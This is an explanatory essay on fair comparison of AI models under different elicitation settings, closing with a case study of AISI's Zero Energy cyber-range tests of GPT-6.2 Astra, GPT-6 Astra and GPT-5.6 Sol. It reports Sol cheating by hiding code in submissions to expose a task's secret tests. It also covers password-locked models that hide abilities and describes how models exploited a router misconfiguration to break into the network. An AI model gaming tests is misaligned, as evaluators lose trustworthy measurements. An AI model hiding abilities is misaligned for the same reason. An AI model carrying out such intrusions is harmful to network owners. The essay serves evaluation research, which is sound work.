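| Same settings | Both get the default limit of 2 million tokens | 5% | 12% | B |
| Same number of trials | The tester tries both limits on each model and keeps the better score | 30% | 12% | A |
| Same cost | The budget buys 2 million of A's tokens or 20 million of B's | 5% | 12% | B |
| Each model at its best | The tester raises the limit until neither score improves | At least 30% | 12% | A |
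| An attacker's effort | An attacker with many targets makes a short attempt on each | 40 million tokens per success | 17 million tokens per success | B |

The last row depends on the attacker. With long attempts, A needs 167 million tokens per success (50 million divided by 0.30), so an attacker who can move on to another target does better with short attempts. But if the attacker wants one particular target and A can't break into it with 2 million tokens, repeating short attempts won't help, and A with 50 million tokens is the more dangerous model.

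### Which meaning suits which decision?

Comparing models with the same settings makes sense for a company that wants to replace the model in a product without changing anything else. Giving each method an equal number of trials suits research on training methods, as long as a trial costs about the same for each. Buyers with a fixed budget care about comparisons at equal cost.

Testers need to compare each model at its best to support a claim that one is more capable than another, such as the claim behind the EU's "similarly safe or safer" exemption. They can only approximate this, because someone may later find a better prompt. Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that the right amount of elicitation is an open question.

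For decisions about releases and safeguards, the most relevant amount of tuning effort is the amount attackers would actually put in. That varies a lot. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes that testers should be at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model.

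The standard works best when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because the developer can repeat the test as techniques improve and add safeguards if the results get worse. If anyone can download the model, no test team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". What attackers can get from an open-weight model is therefore close to the best it can do with any technique, including those not yet invented.

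### Fixed tuning rules

Testers can make a comparison harder to manipulate by agreeing on the tuning rules in advance. AlgoPerf, the benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, sets such rules for comparing training algorithms. It measures how long each algorithm takes to reach a target error on fixed hardware, across tasks such as image classification, speech recognition and translation.

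Entrants choose between two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, the entrant supplies a search space and gets a limited number of trials, which run in parallel. Under self-tuning, the algorithm has to find its own settings, and the time this takes counts against it. Both sets of rules give an advantage to algorithms that are easy to tune. Each algorithm gets one combined score across all the tasks, and the benchmark includes 24 altered versions of the tasks to reveal algorithms that work well only on the originals.

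These rules don't remove the influence of the search space. The benchmark's creators built reference entries for eight optimizers, and AdamW and a close relative scored higher than two momentum methods. They attribute this largely to how hard it is to design good search spaces for the momentum methods. That difficulty is a good reason for an engineer with little time to prefer AdamW, but the result doesn't show that AdamW would still win if an expert tuned every optimizer. Applying the rules also takes a lot of computation. Setting the first record for others to beat took tens of thousands of tuning trials.

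Regulators could apply AlgoPerf's approach to finished models. Each developer would submit a prompt, a scaffold and a reasoning setting for its own model, and an independent agency would run them on hidden tasks with the same limit on tokens or cost. However, AlgoPerf relies on every entrant wanting to win. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score, so someone else would have to do the tuning or at least try to improve on the developer's set-up.

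### Curves instead of single scores

When people can't agree on one level of effort, testers can report performance at several. In the invented example, plotting each model's score against the token limit would show B ahead at low limits and A ahead at high ones. If A gains the same number of points each time the limit doubles, the curves cross at about 5 million tokens. Regulators can then read the gap between the models at whatever number of tokens they expect attackers to use, such as 20 million.

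Measuring a whole curve can take little more compute than measuring the point with the largest budget. If a tester runs each task once with a limit of 50 million tokens and records how many the model used before it succeeded, the same runs also give the success rate at every lower limit. This assumes that the model works the same way whatever the limit. A model may take shortcuts if it is told it has only 2 million tokens, so the tester should check a few points with separate runs at lower limits. The formula for the expected best score gives a similar curve for the number of configurations tried, using trials the researcher has already run.

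Small samples make curves less reliable. With 100 tasks, B's 7-point lead at 2 million tokens is about 1.8 standard errors, while A's 18-point lead at 50 million is about 3.2. The tester could be fairly confident that A wins with a large budget but not that the ranking reverses with a small one. A curve also shows the effect of only the kind of effort on its horizontal axis. If the scaffold wastes most of A's tokens, testing A with more tokens reveals little about how it could perform in a better scaffold.

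### Several scaffolds

Testers can reduce that problem by running every model in several scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues' measure of agreement between scaffolds makes it possible to estimate how many they need. If two single scaffolds agree on the ranking with reliability r, the average over k scaffolds has a reliability of

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

as long as the scaffolds are like random draws from those a tester might have used.

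| Benchmark | One scaffold | Average of three | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Three scaffolds are plenty for ranking the models on CORE-Bench Hard, but even ten would leave the ranking on Online-Mind2Web doubtful. Testing five models with ten scaffolds each means running the whole benchmark 50 times.

The average shows how a model does in a typical scaffold. To estimate what a skilled attacker could do, the tester needs each model's best scaffold, but the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be inflated by luck. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing each model's scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

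### Who should do the tuning?

The people who know a method best usually have a stake in it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* describes the conflict of interest when the inventors of a new training algorithm also control the baselines in the paper introducing it. Independent retuning studies avoid this conflict, but supporters of a losing method can always find fault with the details. Such studies also shift the burden of proof from the inventors to outsiders, who must redo the work.

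Outside testers of finished models often depend on the developer too. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. Such a guide makes testers less likely to run the new model badly, but they may still run the reference model badly if they have no guide for it.

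The same evaluation shows why testers have to agree on scoring as well as tuning. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Suppose a model appears to succeed in 60 of 100 runs but cheats in 15 of those 60. It scores 60% if the tester ignores the cheating, 45% if cheating counts as failure, and 53% if the tester excludes those runs. A tester who applied different rules to two models could create a 15-point gap between models with identical results. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so this is partly an elicitation problem.

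### Checking the set-up

Evaluators can check their setup for serious faults with little effort by trying to reproduce the developer's published score. CAISI did this before it compared DeepSeek V4 with American models. The check works best on a benchmark that resembles the main test. It misses small faults because scores also vary by chance. For example, a score of 90% on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 2 points.

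Under the AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments, researchers establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a pilot study. They then report the techniques that failed along with those that worked. In a comparison, this record would show whether the testers had tried ten techniques on the new model and only one on the old. The institute says current methods often transfer poorly from one model to another, so using the new model's prompt on the old one isn't enough for a fair comparison.

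Testers also need to know when to stop tuning, and the reasons for a model's failures can help them decide. Some failures are spurious, such as when the model formats a command wrongly, submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left, or waits for a human who isn't there. A small change to the prompt or scaffold fixes these on almost any task. Other failures, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, have no obvious fix. Some failures fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. If a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, telling it to hurry would help on that task but might hurt on others.

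A reasonable rule is to fix every spurious failure in both models, then make a serious attempt to fix the most common remaining failures, using practice tasks that don't count towards the score. This aims to set up both models equally well, even if one needs far more hours of work. Suppose models A and B each fail 50 of 100 tasks, but 5 of A's failures and 20 of B's come from badly formatted commands. If fixing the format turned all of those failures into successes, B would lead by 15 points.

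The rule is laborious because someone has to read the record of every failed run. It also relies on judgment, and a tester who expects the new model to win may be quicker to label its failures spurious. A second reader can check the labels. Some warning signs don't depend on labels. The set-up is probably faulty if a model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones, or if a new model follows instructions less reliably than its predecessor.

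Testers can also check how well they bring out a model's abilities by using a password-locked model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If they can't bring out the hidden ability without the password, they are probably missing abilities in other models too.

### An older model as a control on Zero Energy

Testers can also give an older model the same test as the new one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was the oldest, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls it the control.

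Each run began on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. To succeed, the model had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research department's systems. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
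| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Comparing that run with another model's typical run would be a clear case of reporting the best of many trials.

A control was especially useful here because the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a mistake in the router's configuration let a model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. Someone who saw only the Astra results could reasonably wonder whether any recent model would have got in.

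Sol's failures count against that suspicion if Sol had the same accidental access. It probably did, because the mistake was in the network's router, not in the set-up of a particular model. But if AISI tested Sol on a different version of the network, the comparison would mix the head start with the difference in ability and would be poor evidence that either Astra model is better than Sol.

The scaffold and token budget are harder to judge, because the success counts alone don't show whether they were equal. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

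If all three models had the same scaffold and budget, the result is strong evidence that the Astra models are better at this task under those conditions. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its success rate is probably below 22%, because a model with that rate would fail all 12 only about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is probably above 78%. Even those two limits are 2.5 apart on the log-odds scale, while Opus 4.5 gained 1.6 on CORE-Bench by moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code. The scaffold could explain the whole gap only if it suited Sol even worse than CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.5.

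Even with equal budgets, Sol's failures wouldn't show that it can't break into the network. GPT-6 Astra's median success cost 2.6 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's. If Sol needed 2.6 times as much as GPT-6 Astra, a typical success would cost about $1,100. A limit that was generous for the newer models could have stopped Sol every time, even though an attacker might pay that much. Testing Sol at several budgets, up to a few thousand dollars per run, would help show whether it lacks the ability or is just less efficient.

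If Sol had a smaller budget, its failures are much weaker evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have cut short at least half of Astra's successful runs. If Sol had a larger budget and still failed, the conclusion would be stronger than with equal budgets, for the same reason that deliberately unequal effort strengthened OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3.

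AISI probably didn't have time to tailor its set-up closely to GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Constantin, it tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. But AISI could have refined the scaffold while testing GPT-6 Astra, which might have helped GPT-6.2 Astra more than Sol.

Other tests also suggest a real difference in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber, a benchmark that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better on the easy, medium and hard challenges. It also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol missed, and its successful runs were much cheaper at the same price per token. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

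Even so, the results on Zero Energy may exaggerate the difference in skill, because a small gap in skill can produce a large gap in success rates over a long attack. If an attack has 20 steps and each succeeds independently 95% of the time, the whole attack works 36% of the time. At 85% per step, it works only 4% of the time. Real models can retry failed steps, so this calculation overstates the effect, but it shows how two models with fairly similar skills could end up at 12 out of 12 and zero. For the same reason, an elicitation prompt that made each of Sol's steps slightly more reliable could raise its success rate on the whole network by much more.

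One important conclusion doesn't depend on Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 attempts. Its safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and the model had more access than AISI had intended. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity partly because it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, and these successes are direct evidence of that. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better elicitation could only reveal more capability.

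The next version of Zero Energy will test models separately from outside the network and from an existing foothold inside it, which will show how much the accidental access mattered. AISI also plans to test other companies' models, some of which may work less well in the same scaffold.
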